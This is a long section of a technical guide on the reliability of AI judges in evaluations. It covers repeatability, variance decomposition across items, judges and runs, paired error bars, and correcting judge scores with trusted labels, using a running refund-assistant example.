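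These figures come from an unusually demanding test, since one swap among ten near-tied solutions counts as a failure. Pass-or-fail verdicts on clearly good and clearly bad replies should be much steadier. Zhu and Zhang also concede that they set their thresholds without a pilot, and that no judge of the kind they tested could have met them. A small pilot would have shown this with about 2% as many calls.

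#### Batch-independent inference

A partial fix for the arithmetic differences has been available since 2025. Zhu and Zhang cite work by Thinking Machines Lab (2025) and the vLLM project (2026) on software that performs the additions in the same way whatever the batch size, but runs somewhat slower. A team that hosts its own judge can switch this mode on in vLLM, an open-source program for running models.

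Zhu and Zhang tested the batch-independent mode on their own server. With no other traffic, 98.7% of the well-formed rankings matched between runs. With eight other streams of requests running, 89.3% matched, which is similar to the best of the shared services. The mode should have prevented this drop, so something else in the setup was probably still sensitive to load. They tested only one model on one server and did not record the server's driver version, so the result does not show that batch-independent software fails in general. Still, a team should test its own server under a realistic load before relying on identical output.

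### Updates behind a fixed name

A judge can also change because the provider replaces the model. A model name without a date may point to whichever version the provider currently offers. A dated name is safer, but it fixes only the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anthropic warns, in documentation quoted by Zhu and Zhang, that changes to the surrounding software can still cause "minor differences in observable behavior".

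Some providers return a fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration behind each response, but a constant fingerprint does not guarantee repeatable verdicts. In Zhu and Zhang's tests, DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, yet only 87.9% of its rankings matched between runs. OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 values in one day, and runs with the same fingerprint agreed 85.4% of the time, slightly less often than runs with different ones (88.4%).

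In *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) advises evaluators to record the model version, provider and settings alongside full logs. It notes that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. The refund team should also judge the old and new assistants' replies in the same session, alternating between them, so that any change in the service affects both. If the team compared today's verdicts on the new version with last month's on the old one, it could not tell a change in the assistant from a change in the judge.

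### Measures of repeatability

The flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common verdict) / N

If a judge passes a reply on 43 of 50 runs, the flip rate is 7/50, or 14%. The chance that two runs disagree is higher, at 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%. With few runs, the measured flip rate tends to be too low. A reply that the judge is equally likely to pass or fail has a true flip rate of 50%, but the expected figure over three runs is only 25%, because the runs either split 2–1, which gives a flip rate of 33%, or all agree, which gives 0%.

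The total agreement rate over N runs is the share of items that get the same result every time. Atıl and colleagues report it for both the raw text and the answer that code extracts from that text. The raw version is stricter, since a judge can word its explanation differently and still reach the same verdict. The rate also falls as N grows, so it means little unless N is reported with it. If a judge passes each reply with probability 0.86 on each run, the expected total agreement is 47% over five runs and 22% over ten.

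For the assistant's own answers, evaluators often report whether it succeeds at least once in k attempts (pass@k) or every time (pass^k). If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, these are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

| Chance of success on one run | At least once in five | In most of five | Every time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 77.4% |
| 0.86 | over 99.9% | 97.8% | 47.0% |
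| 0.55 | 98.2% | 59.3% | 5.0% |

Measuring whether at least one attempt succeeds makes sense when something can pick out the good attempt, as when a programmer runs tests on five versions of a program. The shop's customers get one reply each, so they can't choose the best of five. A question with a 0.55 chance of success would look almost solved by this measure, yet nearly half of the customers who asked it would get a bad reply.

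### Fifty judgements of the same pair

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks. Each judge compared every pair 50 times at temperature 1 and could choose either answer or a tie. The mean flip rate was 13.6%.

Few of the tasks had flip rates close to that average. The median was 4% for GPT-4o mini and 6% for GPT-4.1 mini. Of the 58 combinations of judge and task, 25 had no flips and 16 had flip rates above 20%. The highest was 56%; a rate above 50% is possible because there were three possible verdicts. Yagubyan concludes from the mean that about one in seven verdicts would change on a rerun. But the per-task figures imply that two runs would disagree at least 18% of the time, because either run could depart from the usual verdict.

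Yagubyan then drew smaller samples from the 50 trials to see how many votes a sample needed for its majority to match the majority of all 50.

| Tasks | Trials for a 90% chance of matching | Trials for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with mean flip rates below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with mean flip rates of 10% or more | 15 | more than 50 |

The abstract gives an average of 11 trials, "rising to 15" for unstable tasks. Those 15 trials give unstable tasks only a 90% chance of matching, so settling them takes more trials than the abstract suggests.

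The study shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so its flips combine random variation with position bias. At temperature zero, the mean flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan suggests that small variations in the provider's computing caused the remaining flips, but order effects could have caused some of them. The judges were small, older models, and Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers. The refund team therefore can't adopt 11 trials as a standard for a different judge and different replies.

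### How many runs

Suppose the judge gives its usual verdict on a reply with probability p on each run. The chance that the majority of five runs gives that verdict is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

Five runs raise 0.86 to 0.98, but they raise 0.55 only to 0.59. Reaching 95% from 0.55 would take about 270 runs.

This is why an average flip rate is a poor basis for choosing the number of runs. Suppose the judge gives its usual verdict every time on 70 of 100 replies, and with probability 0.55 on the other 30. The average is 0.865. If every reply had that probability, the majority of five votes would match the usual verdict with probability of about 0.98. The actual probability is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.593, or 0.878. Yagubyan's results show the same effect. A single trial matched the majority of 50 trials with probability 0.866. If that had been true of every task, three trials would have been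 enough to reach 95%, but the study needed 11.

Limiting the extra runs to items whose verdicts vary reduces the number of calls. Yagubyan recommends screening all items with 5 to 10 trials, then running 20 to 50 on the ambiguous ones. The refund team could judge each of its 120 replies five times and add 15 runs for any reply with a split vote. If 30 replies split, that takes 600 + 450 = 1,050 calls, compared with 2,400 for judging every reply 20 times. Screening with only three runs would miss more ambiguous replies, because a reply with p = 0.55 gets three identical verdicts 26% of the time but five identical verdicts only 7% of the time.

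The team has to set this plan before it sees any verdicts and keep every run. Rerunning the judge on a reply until it returns the verdict the team wants would turn random variation into bias. If the verdicts on a reply are still split almost evenly after 20 runs, the judge can't settle it, and a person should read the reply.

Fewer runs may be enough when only the average score matters. Suppose that for each version of the assistant, 30 of the 120 judged replies pass with probability 0.55 and the rest always get the same verdict. The total number of passes in one run then has a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.55 × 0.45), or 2.7, and the difference between the two versions has a standard deviation of 3.9. In case A of the earlier example, the new version gained four judged passes, from 88 to 92, so with a single run the judge's own variation could account for the gain. Averaging five runs reduces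 the standard deviation of the difference to 1.7, but does not reduce the uncertainty from testing only 120 questions.

In some settings, repeated runs add very little. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered study of essay scoring, ran judges at temperature 0.7 and measured the dependability of their scores, with 1 being perfect. Nine judges reached at least 0.80 with one run, and the other three needed two. The essays differed enough in quality that the judges' random variation mattered little. The study attributes 38% to 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge, to the choice of temperature.

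Zhu and Zhang found in two tests that the number of runs needed depends heavily on the gaps between the solutions being compared. For the ranking of ten solutions, they simulated adding up each solution's ranks over several runs. Two of these combined rankings matched exactly 94% of the time with three runs each, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine. For the near-tied solutions in the first test, a simulation with as many as 748,000 calls never reached the required correlation in 500 attempts. In about a third of the groups, at least two solutions had exactly equal scores, so no number of runs could establish an order between them.

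### Errors that stay the same

Repetition cannot remove a bias that is present in every run, such as a preference for the first reply. *LLM Judges as Raters* notes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". In that study, changing the temperature barely altered how harsh or lenient a judge was. For each of the 11 judges tested at both temperature settings, the average score moved by at most 9 points on a 1,000-point scale.

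In the Thai study, three answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the official grading rules did not specify how to mark this. One examiner gave them 1 or 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 models judge the same answers, and none consistently took the strict view. Claude 4.6 Opus, the most repeatable judge in the three-seed test, gave the three answers between 5.5 and 7. Running it again would produce almost the same scores and would not reveal that a qualified examiner would have failed all three.

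The refund team can expose such errors only by changing something between runs. In Yagubyan's study, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Running the original prompt 50 times could not have revealed this. When comparing replies, the team should also swap their order in half of the runs and report the two halves separately.

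## Separating the sources of uncertainty in a score

A score of 84% might have been different with other questions, another judge or another run. Its standard error is the standard deviation the score would have over many repeats of the evaluation, so it depends on what changes between repeats. A team that repeats only the runs gets a small standard error that leaves out any difference between judges.

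Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for measuring people, handles several sources of variation together. It treats the questions, judges and runs in a test as samples from larger sets that the team could equally have used. A first study estimates how much scores vary with each source, and the team then uses those estimates to predict the standard error of scores under other designs, such as one with more judges and fewer runs.

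### The variance of an average score

Suppose the refund team has written more questions that need judgement and now has 200 of them. Each of J judges grades every stored reply R times. For n items, the variance of the average score is

V_item/n + V_judge/J + V_item-by-judge/(nJ) + V_run/(nJR)

and the standard error is its square root. V_item is the variation between items, and V_judge is the variation in how lenient the judges are overall. V_item-by-judge covers disagreements about particular replies, as when a lenient judge is unusually harsh on one of them. V_run is the variation when the same judge grades the same reply again.

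The table uses illustrative values of 0.16, 0.002, 0.03 and 0.04 for the four variances.

| | One judge, one run | One judge, five runs | Three judges, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.00080 | 0.00080 | 0.00080 |
| Judges | 0.00200 | 0.00200 | 0.00067 |
| Items by judges | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | 0.00005 |
| Runs | 0.00020 | 0.00004 | 0.00007 |
| Total variance | 0.00315 | 0.00299 | 0.00158 |
| Standard error | 0.056 | 0.055 | 0.040 |
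| Judge calls | 200 | 1,000 | 600 |

V_judge is the smallest of the four values, but it matters most with one judge because it is divided only by the number of judges. A variance of 0.002 means that the judges' average pass rates have a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, and a single judge's leniency shifts all 200 verdicts in the same direction. Five runs help little because they shrink a term that was only 6% of the total. Even with unlimited items, one judge would leave a standard error of 0.045, which is larger than the standard error with three judges and 200 items.

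The usual error bar leaves out the variance between judges. With one judge, the spread of the 200 verdicts reflects only the item, item-by-judge and run variances, so the team would calculate √(0.23/200), or 0.034, instead of 0.056. More items make the mistake worse, because the interval narrows around one judge's average. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested this on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. With 2,000 comparisons, nominal 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

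### Estimating the four variances

One trial can supply all four estimates if every judge grades every item several times. With three judges, five runs and the illustrative values, the team would expect these results:

| What the team calculates | Expected result | What it subtracts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of one judge's repeated verdicts on one reply, averaged over all replies and judges | 0.0400 | Nothing | V_run = 0.04 |
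| Variance of each judge's average for each reply, after removing the overall effects of judge and item | 0.0380 | V_run/5 | V_item-by-judge = 0.03 |
| Variance of the three judges' overall averages | 0.00219 | V_item-by-judge/200 + V_run/1,000 | V_judge = 0.002 |
| Variance of the 200 item averages | 0.1727 | V_item-by-judge/3 + V_run/15 | V_item = 0.16 |

The subtractions remove variation that an average still contains from the levels below it. With only one run, the first row is missing, and the team cannot tell the verdict a judge would usually give a reply from one it gave by chance.

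Each repeat also has to be a newly generated response. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that the service handling the judge calls had returned stored copies of earlier responses for 99.8% of the repeats. The run variance appeared to be zero until Anand noticed the repeated response identifiers.

Three judges give only a rough estimate of V_judge. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) reports a simulation in which three judge models gave an estimate of 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The team should therefore try several plausible values of V_judge when it plans a test. It can add the wording of the judge's prompt as another source of uncertainty in the same way, and new wordings are easier to find than new judges.

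### What counts as a sample

The term V_judge/J treats the judges as a random sample from all the judges the team might have used. If the team wants to know only what its own three judges would conclude, their leniency is fixed and the term drops out. The standard error in the example then falls from 0.040 to 0.030, but the result applies only to those three judges.

A team may also use only some members of a fixed panel. For J judges drawn from a panel of T, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, replace the judge term with

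(V_judge/J) × (T − J)/(T − 1)

which is zero when the whole panel takes part. They also show how to use a whole panel cheaply, by rotating the judges so that each one grades an equal share of the items. In the refund example, rotating three judges over 200 replies gives a standard error of 0.043 with only 200 calls, compared with 0.040 for 600 calls. The team loses the ability to see where judges disagree, and it should give both versions' replies to a question to the same judge.

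NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the fixed set of test questions, from generalized accuracy across the broader population of similar questions. Error bars for generalized accuracy are wider because they include uncertainty from the choice of questions, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Customers will ask the refund assistant questions that are not in the test, so the team needs the wider error bars.

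Some published error bars cover only reruns of the same tasks. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for agents, separated four of 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing reanalysed the results to include uncertainty from the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, the intervals separated none of the 16 pairs.

### Newly generated answers

So far the judges have graded stored replies, so V_item includes the luck of each reply. If the assistant writes G new replies to each question, the formula gains a term,

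V_answer/(nG)

and the run term becomes V_run/(nGJR). V_item now covers only lasting differences between questions. Suppose 0.06 of the original 0.16 came from the luck of the reply. With four replies per question, the item and answer terms add up to 0.10/200 + 0.06/800, or 0.00058, instead of 0.00080.

How much this helps depends on the assistant. On MT-Bench, scored from 1 to 10, Zhu and colleagues estimated an answer variance of 0.266 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.000 for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The variance between judges was 0.34 to 0.95, depending on the model, and made up more than 94% of the variance of the average score when one judge graded one answer to each question. With five calls per question, a single judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did 51% of the time. Having five judges grade one answer reduced this to 27%, and giving each judge a newly generated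 answer reduced it to 20%.

### The largest source varies by task

On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, Messing attributed 43.8% of the variance to differences between judges and another 16.7% to their disagreements about particular items. Using three judges and three prompt wordings would halve the standard error but take nine times as many calls as a single judge and prompt. Adding two more wordings and making each call eight times would reduce it by only another 5%, with 120 times as many calls as the single judge and prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored against an answer key rather than by judges, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance.

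Repeated runs matter more in some other evaluations. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, reports more variation between trials than between scenarios on all nine of its metrics. In the study of 50 repeated judgements, Yagubyan also had judges score single answers, and 44.7% of the variance in those scores came from changes within the same question. A small pilot on the team's own replies is therefore a better guide than another benchmark's percentages.

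### Error bars for a comparison

In the refund team's original test of 200 items, the old version passed 160 and the new one passed 168. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a pass rate p as √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.8 percentage points for the old version and 2.6 for the new one. If the two versions had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.8² + 2.6²), or 3.8 points.

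Because both versions answered the same questions, the team can get a more accurate standard error for the difference by subtracting the scores question by question. Each difference d is 1 if only the new version passed, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. The paired standard error is √(Var(d)/n), where n is the number of questions.

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% confidence interval for the gain of 4 points |
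|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 3.8 points | −3.5 to 11.5 |
| Paired: 16 items improved, 8 got worse | 2.4 points | −0.8 to 8.8 |
| Paired: 10 items improved, 2 got worse | 1.7 points | 0.6 to 7.4 |

All three rows describe the same rise from 80% to 84%, but only the last has a 95% interval that excludes zero improvement. The team therefore has to keep the verdict on every item. These intervals don't account for uncertainty from the choice of judge.

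#### Item noise and sampling noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance of a paired comparison into data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions, and prediction noise, which comes from random variation in each model's answers. Collecting more answers per question reduces only prediction noise. Across many tests with objectively correct answers, Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions.

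Averaging several answers per task can make much smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval's 164 programming tasks, a typical unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8, and pairing with averaged answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. These runs each generate new answers, whereas the five runs in the first table helped little because they only regraded stored replies. Wang's data include no judges, so the refund team should expect such gains mainly on its coded checks.

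Lowering the assistant's temperature is not a substitute for averaging repeated answers. Miller describes a true-or-false test where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance of a single score is 1/4, with 1/12 from the questions and 1/6 from random answers. Averaging four answers per question halves this total, and averaging more can remove at most two thirds of it. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. The random part disappears, but the question part triples to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

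#### When a judge favours one version

If the same judge grades both versions, its general leniency cancels out of the difference in scores, but any bias toward one version's style remains. Anand calls the variance from this bias the system-by-judge variance. It is divided only by the number of judges, so adding items cannot reduce it.

Anand analysed about 350,000 judgements of up to 59 systems on four sets of questions. With one judge and MT-Bench's usual 80 questions, the smallest detectable difference was 0.54 points on a 0–5 scale. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench that Anand collected from published papers were smaller, with a median of 0.17. This threshold applies to claims meant to hold for other judges too, and it would be lower for a claim about one named judge's scores.

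The number of judges needed also depends on the population they are drawn from and the instructions they follow. Anand defined adequate reliability as at least 80% of the variance in systems' average scores coming from real differences between the systems. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak one, an older one and a duplicate. With 30 MT-Bench questions, adequate reliability took 25 judges drawn from a population like all nine, but only five from one like the six current models. In a separate comparison, replacing a general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed from 18 to three.

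Asking judges which of two answers was better nearly removed the system-by-judge variance, and one judge was enough. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so the evaluator has to balance the order. This part of the study covered only 12 systems and four judges.

#### Related questions

These formulas assume that the items are independent. Suppose the refund team's 200 questions are 50 customer problems, each worded in four ways. A version that gets the policy wrong on one wording will probably get it wrong on the others, so the test provides less information than 200 separate problems would.

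Miller corrects for this by adding the product of the deviations for every pair of items in the same group, or cluster. If each cluster has m items and their differences have a correlation r, the correction multiplies the standard error by about √(1 + (m − 1)r). With four wordings and r = 0.5, the factor is 1.58. This raises the smallest standard error in the paired example from 1.7 to 2.7 points and widens its interval to −1.3 to 9.3, which now includes zero. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

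Several answers to one question also form a cluster, so a team that runs 200 questions five times does not have 1,000 independent results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, handles this by resampling whole clusters instead of single answers. For more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a statistical model that assumes all clusters have the same level of correlation and estimates that level. Miller's formula doesn't need that assumption, so comparing the two results is a useful check.

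### Why shared bias is missing

Every term in the variance formula measures differences, so the formula does not detect a bias that all the judges share. If every judge passes an extra 5% of replies because the replies are courteous, the average rises by five points, but the judges differ no more than before. The standard error may be 0.040 with or without this bias. Adding judges of the same kind would reduce the standard error without correcting the average. Errors that judges tend to make together cause the same problem, and measuring them through the effective number of judges requires trusted labels.

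A bias shared by the judges can look like a real difference between replies. Kishore simulated three judge models scoring 120 English learners' written requests from 0 to 5, and made the models, but not the human raters, favour longer texts. With four prompts and three models, the scores had a reliability of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the average human rating. Each additional 9.5 words (one standard deviation of length) raised the models' scores by 0.23 points relative to the human scores. The variance analysis counted part of this length effect as differences in quality. Kishore detected the bias by checking whether the gap between model and human scores grew with length, which requires human scores.

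### When a reliability figure describes the test

Some teams try to assess a judge from a single set of its verdicts, without labels or repeated runs. Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that the resulting figure may mostly reflect the test rather than the judge.

Zhu built 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten facts, and each answer contained a random selection of them. False or irrelevant sentences replaced most of the missing facts. Because Zhu had assembled the answers, Zhu knew the correct verdict on every fact. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked each fact as present or absent, and its output was readable for 180 answers.

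The first statistic was the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, a measure of internal consistency:

KR-20 = [K/(K − 1)] × [1 − Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²]

Here K is the number of checklist lines, pⱼ is the share of answers marked as containing fact j, and s² is the variance of the answers' total scores. The coefficient is high when answers that contain one fact tend to contain the others too. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free labels. The 0.522 therefore can't be read as the judge's reliability, because a judge that made no errors would get almost the same value.

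The two coefficients were nearly equal partly by luck. The judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, and that many independent errors would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.470. But its errors clustered within answers and questions, which raised the coefficient again. With only 13 questions left after excluding the unreadable outputs, the 95% interval for the difference between the coefficients was −0.073 to 0.074.

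In a simulation that shows the problem more generally, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in completeness. KR-20 averaged 0.01 when every answer had the same chance of containing each fact, and 0.68 when that chance ranged from 10% in some answers to 90% in others. Judges with error rates of 10% and 20% could also get nearly the same coefficient, 0.451 and 0.457, if the less accurate judge graded a more varied set of answers.

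Zhu recommends calculating every such statistic on error-free labels as well. If a perfect scorer gets a similar value, the statistic does not describe the judge. The table shows the results of this check with a pass mark of five facts out of ten, except for KR-20, which does not use a pass mark.

| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Error-free labels |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
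| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Share of pass-or-fail decisions that are correct | 0.928 | 1 |

The dependability index compares squared distances from the pass mark, so it is not the probability that a pass-or-fail decision is correct. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten facts as a sample from a longer possible checklist, and counts chance variation in which facts were sampled as error, even when the scoring is perfect.

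The labels revealed much more about the judge. It accepted 10.4% of absent facts but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a team could start by rewriting those five. These rates come from one judge and an easy task, since the facts appeared word for word in the answers. They also leave out the 30 unreadable outputs. Counting those as errors would lower the share of correct decisions from 0.928 to 0.795.

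Zhu matches each question a team might ask to the quantity that answers it:

| Question | Quantity | What the team needs | Misleading substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often is the judge's pass or fail correct? | Accuracy against trusted labels | Trusted labels | Dependability index or Livingston–Lewis accuracy |
| On which checklist lines is the judge too lenient or too strict? | Rates of false accepts and false rejects, line by line | Trusted labels | One reliability figure for the whole checklist |
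| Do verdicts depend on how the instructions are worded? | Variance between wordings | Several wordings | Agreement between runs with one wording |
| Do the checklist lines rank answers consistently? | KR-20 | One set of verdicts | KR-20 read as the judge's reliability |
| Would a pass survive a different sample of checklist lines? | Livingston–Lewis consistency and accuracy | One set of verdicts | Accuracy against trusted labels for the current lines |

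To measure the effect of wording, Zhu proposes having the judge grade the same answers under three versions of its instructions. In simulations, this detected variation between wordings even for a judge that never changed its verdict under a fixed wording. But the estimates varied widely (mean 0.177, standard deviation 0.183), so a team that needs a precise figure should use more than three wordings.

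## Correcting judge scores with a smaller set of trusted labels

A larger panel or more runs won't reveal a mistake that every judge makes, so someone has to check the replies. The refund team can't check thousands, but it can use trusted labels for a few hundred to measure how far off the judge's average score is, then correct the average over the rest. The methods below treat the labels as correct, so any errors in them carry over into the corrected score.

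### The pass-rate correction

Let t be the true share of good replies, a the judge's false-accept rate and r its false-reject rate. The judge passes a share 1 − r of the good replies and a share a of the bad ones, so its observed pass rate is

t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a = a + t(1 − a − r)

Solving for t gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-accept rate) / (1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate)

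Suppose the judge passes 70% of replies and has the error rates that Zhu measured for Claude Haiku 4.5 (10.4% false accepts and 0.1% false rejects). The corrected pass rate is (0.70 − 0.104) / (1 − 0.104 − 0.001), or about 0.67. Zhu measured those rates on single checklist lines, so the team would have to measure its own judge's error rates on whole replies.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges and points out that the raw rate can be wrong in either direction. If a judge accepts 30% of bad replies and rejects 10% of good ones, the raw rate is too high when fewer than 75% of the replies are good and too low when more are. The same judge also makes improvements look smaller. If the assistant goes from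 60% good replies to 90%, the raw rate rises only from 66% to 84%.

The denominator, 1 − a − r, is Youden's index, J. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad replies equally often. When J = 0, no formula can recover the true rate from the judge's verdicts.

### Uncertainty in the error rates

The team has to estimate a and r from a limited number of labels. If the judge passes a share p of n replies, and the team has labelled b bad replies and g good ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

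[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² a(1 − a)/b + t² r(1 − r)/g] / J²

The first term is the usual sampling error, and the other two come from the error rates. Dividing by J² enlarges all three when the judge is poor.

Zhu's 95% interval for the false-accept rate is 5.5% to 15.5%. Varying that rate alone across the interval moves the corrected rate between 0.65 and 0.68. The table compares that judge with the lenient one from the earlier kappa example, whose error rates were estimated from 40 bad replies and 160 good ones. Each judge passes 70% of 2,000 new replies.

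| | Judge with Zhu's error rates | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| False accepts | 10.4% | 37.5% |
| False rejects | 0.1% | 9.4% |
| 95% interval for the raw rate | 68.0% to 72.0% | 68.0% to 72.0% |
| Corrected rate | 66.6% | 61.2% |
| 95% interval if the error rates were known exactly | 64.3% to 68.8% | 57.4% to 65.0% |
| 95% interval with uncertain error rates | 63.7% to 69.5% | 48.5% to 73.9% |

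The raw interval is the narrowest, and for both judges it leaves out the corrected rate. For the lenient judge, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labels, so grading a million replies would narrow the last interval by only about one point.

In simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 labels, Lee and colleagues' interval, a refined version of this formula, contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The raw interval almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate. Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels bring the interval's width below 0.1. That example is unusually favourable because its observed rate equals the false-accept rate, so the corrected rate is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. With the same judge and an observed rate of 0.70, the formula gives a width of 0.16 for 200 labels, and reaching 0.1 would take about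 540 labels.

How the labels divide between good and bad replies also matters. Lee and colleagues recommend a ratio of bad to good labelled replies of about

(1/p − 1) × √(a/r)

For the lenient judge, this means 92 bad replies and 108 good ones instead of 40 and 160, which would narrow its interval from 25 points to 21. But the team can't get the extra bad replies by picking ones that the judge failed. None of those are false accepts, so adding them would make the judge's false-accept rate look too low.

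### When two versions need separate error rates

Labelling replies from both versions of the assistant costs twice as much as labelling one, so the team may want to use the same error rates for both. Subtracting one corrected rate from the other then gives

corrected difference = (new observed rate − old observed rate) / J

This can enlarge the observed difference but never reverse it. It is right only if the judge makes errors equally often on both versions.

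Suppose 70% of each version's replies are good, but the new version's bad replies are more courteous. The judge passes 40% of the new version's bad replies and 10% of the old version's, and fails 5% of the good replies from both. The observed pass rates are 78.5% for the new version and 69.5% for the old. Correcting both with the old version's error rates increases the false gain from 9 points to 10.6. Correcting each with its own error rates gives 70% for both.

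Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in real data. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with an answer key. Fiedler then estimated this difference from two judges' verdicts.

| Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
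| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |

With shared rates, the correction put the wrong model ahead by a larger margin than the raw verdicts did, and its 95% intervals excluded the true value. Separate rates removed this false confidence but left the intervals too wide to use. The judges were far worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

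Fiedler therefore advises measuring J on each system's answers before sharing error rates, and reporting both values with their intervals. A large difference in J is a reason not to share error rates, but a small one doesn't make sharing safe. On maths questions, the two models were 0.3 points apart, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

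### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the average directly, without estimating error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues designed it for scientists with many machine-learning predictions and a few costly measurements (*Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023). For the refund team, the judge's verdicts are the predictions and the trusted labels are the measurements. Suppose the judge has graded 2,200 replies from one version.

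1. The team draws 200 replies at random, and people label them.
2. It averages the judge's verdicts on the other 2,000, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. Say the average is 0.82.
3. For each labelled reply, it subtracts the verdict from the label. A false accept gives −1, a false reject gives 1 and a correct verdict gives 0. With four false accepts and no false rejects, the mean is −4/200, or −0.02.
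4. It adds the two numbers, which gives 0.82 − 0.02 = 0.80.

Averaging the verdicts over all 2,200 replies in the second step would hardly change the result. Keeping the labelled replies out makes the two parts independent, so the standard error is simply

√(variance of the verdicts/2,000 + variance of the differences/200)

The more often the judge is right, the smaller the second term. A judge that is wrong often can make the estimate less precise than the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a weight w:

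average label + w × (judge's average on unlabelled replies − judge's average on labelled replies)

Setting w to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. *PPI++* calculates w from the data. The table shows the results of both methods for the example judge and the lenient judge, using the same 200 labelled replies, of which 160 are good.

| | Judge in the example | Lenient judge |
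|---|---|---|
| False accepts | 4 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| False rejects | 0 of 160 | 15 of 160 |
| 95% margin from the labels alone | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| Original method | ±2.6 points | ±5.6 points |
| Best weight | ±2.5 points | ±4.8 points |
| Labels needed for that margin without a judge | About 990 | About 270 |

The lenient judge agrees with the reviewers on 85% of replies, yet 2,000 of its verdicts are worth only about 70 extra labels.

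The claim in *PPI++* that its intervals "always improve" on those from labels alone holds only for large samples. The team has to estimate the weight from the same few labels, which adds error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that the method helps only above a minimum number of labels, and that it always does worse than the labels alone if verdicts and labels are uncorrelated.

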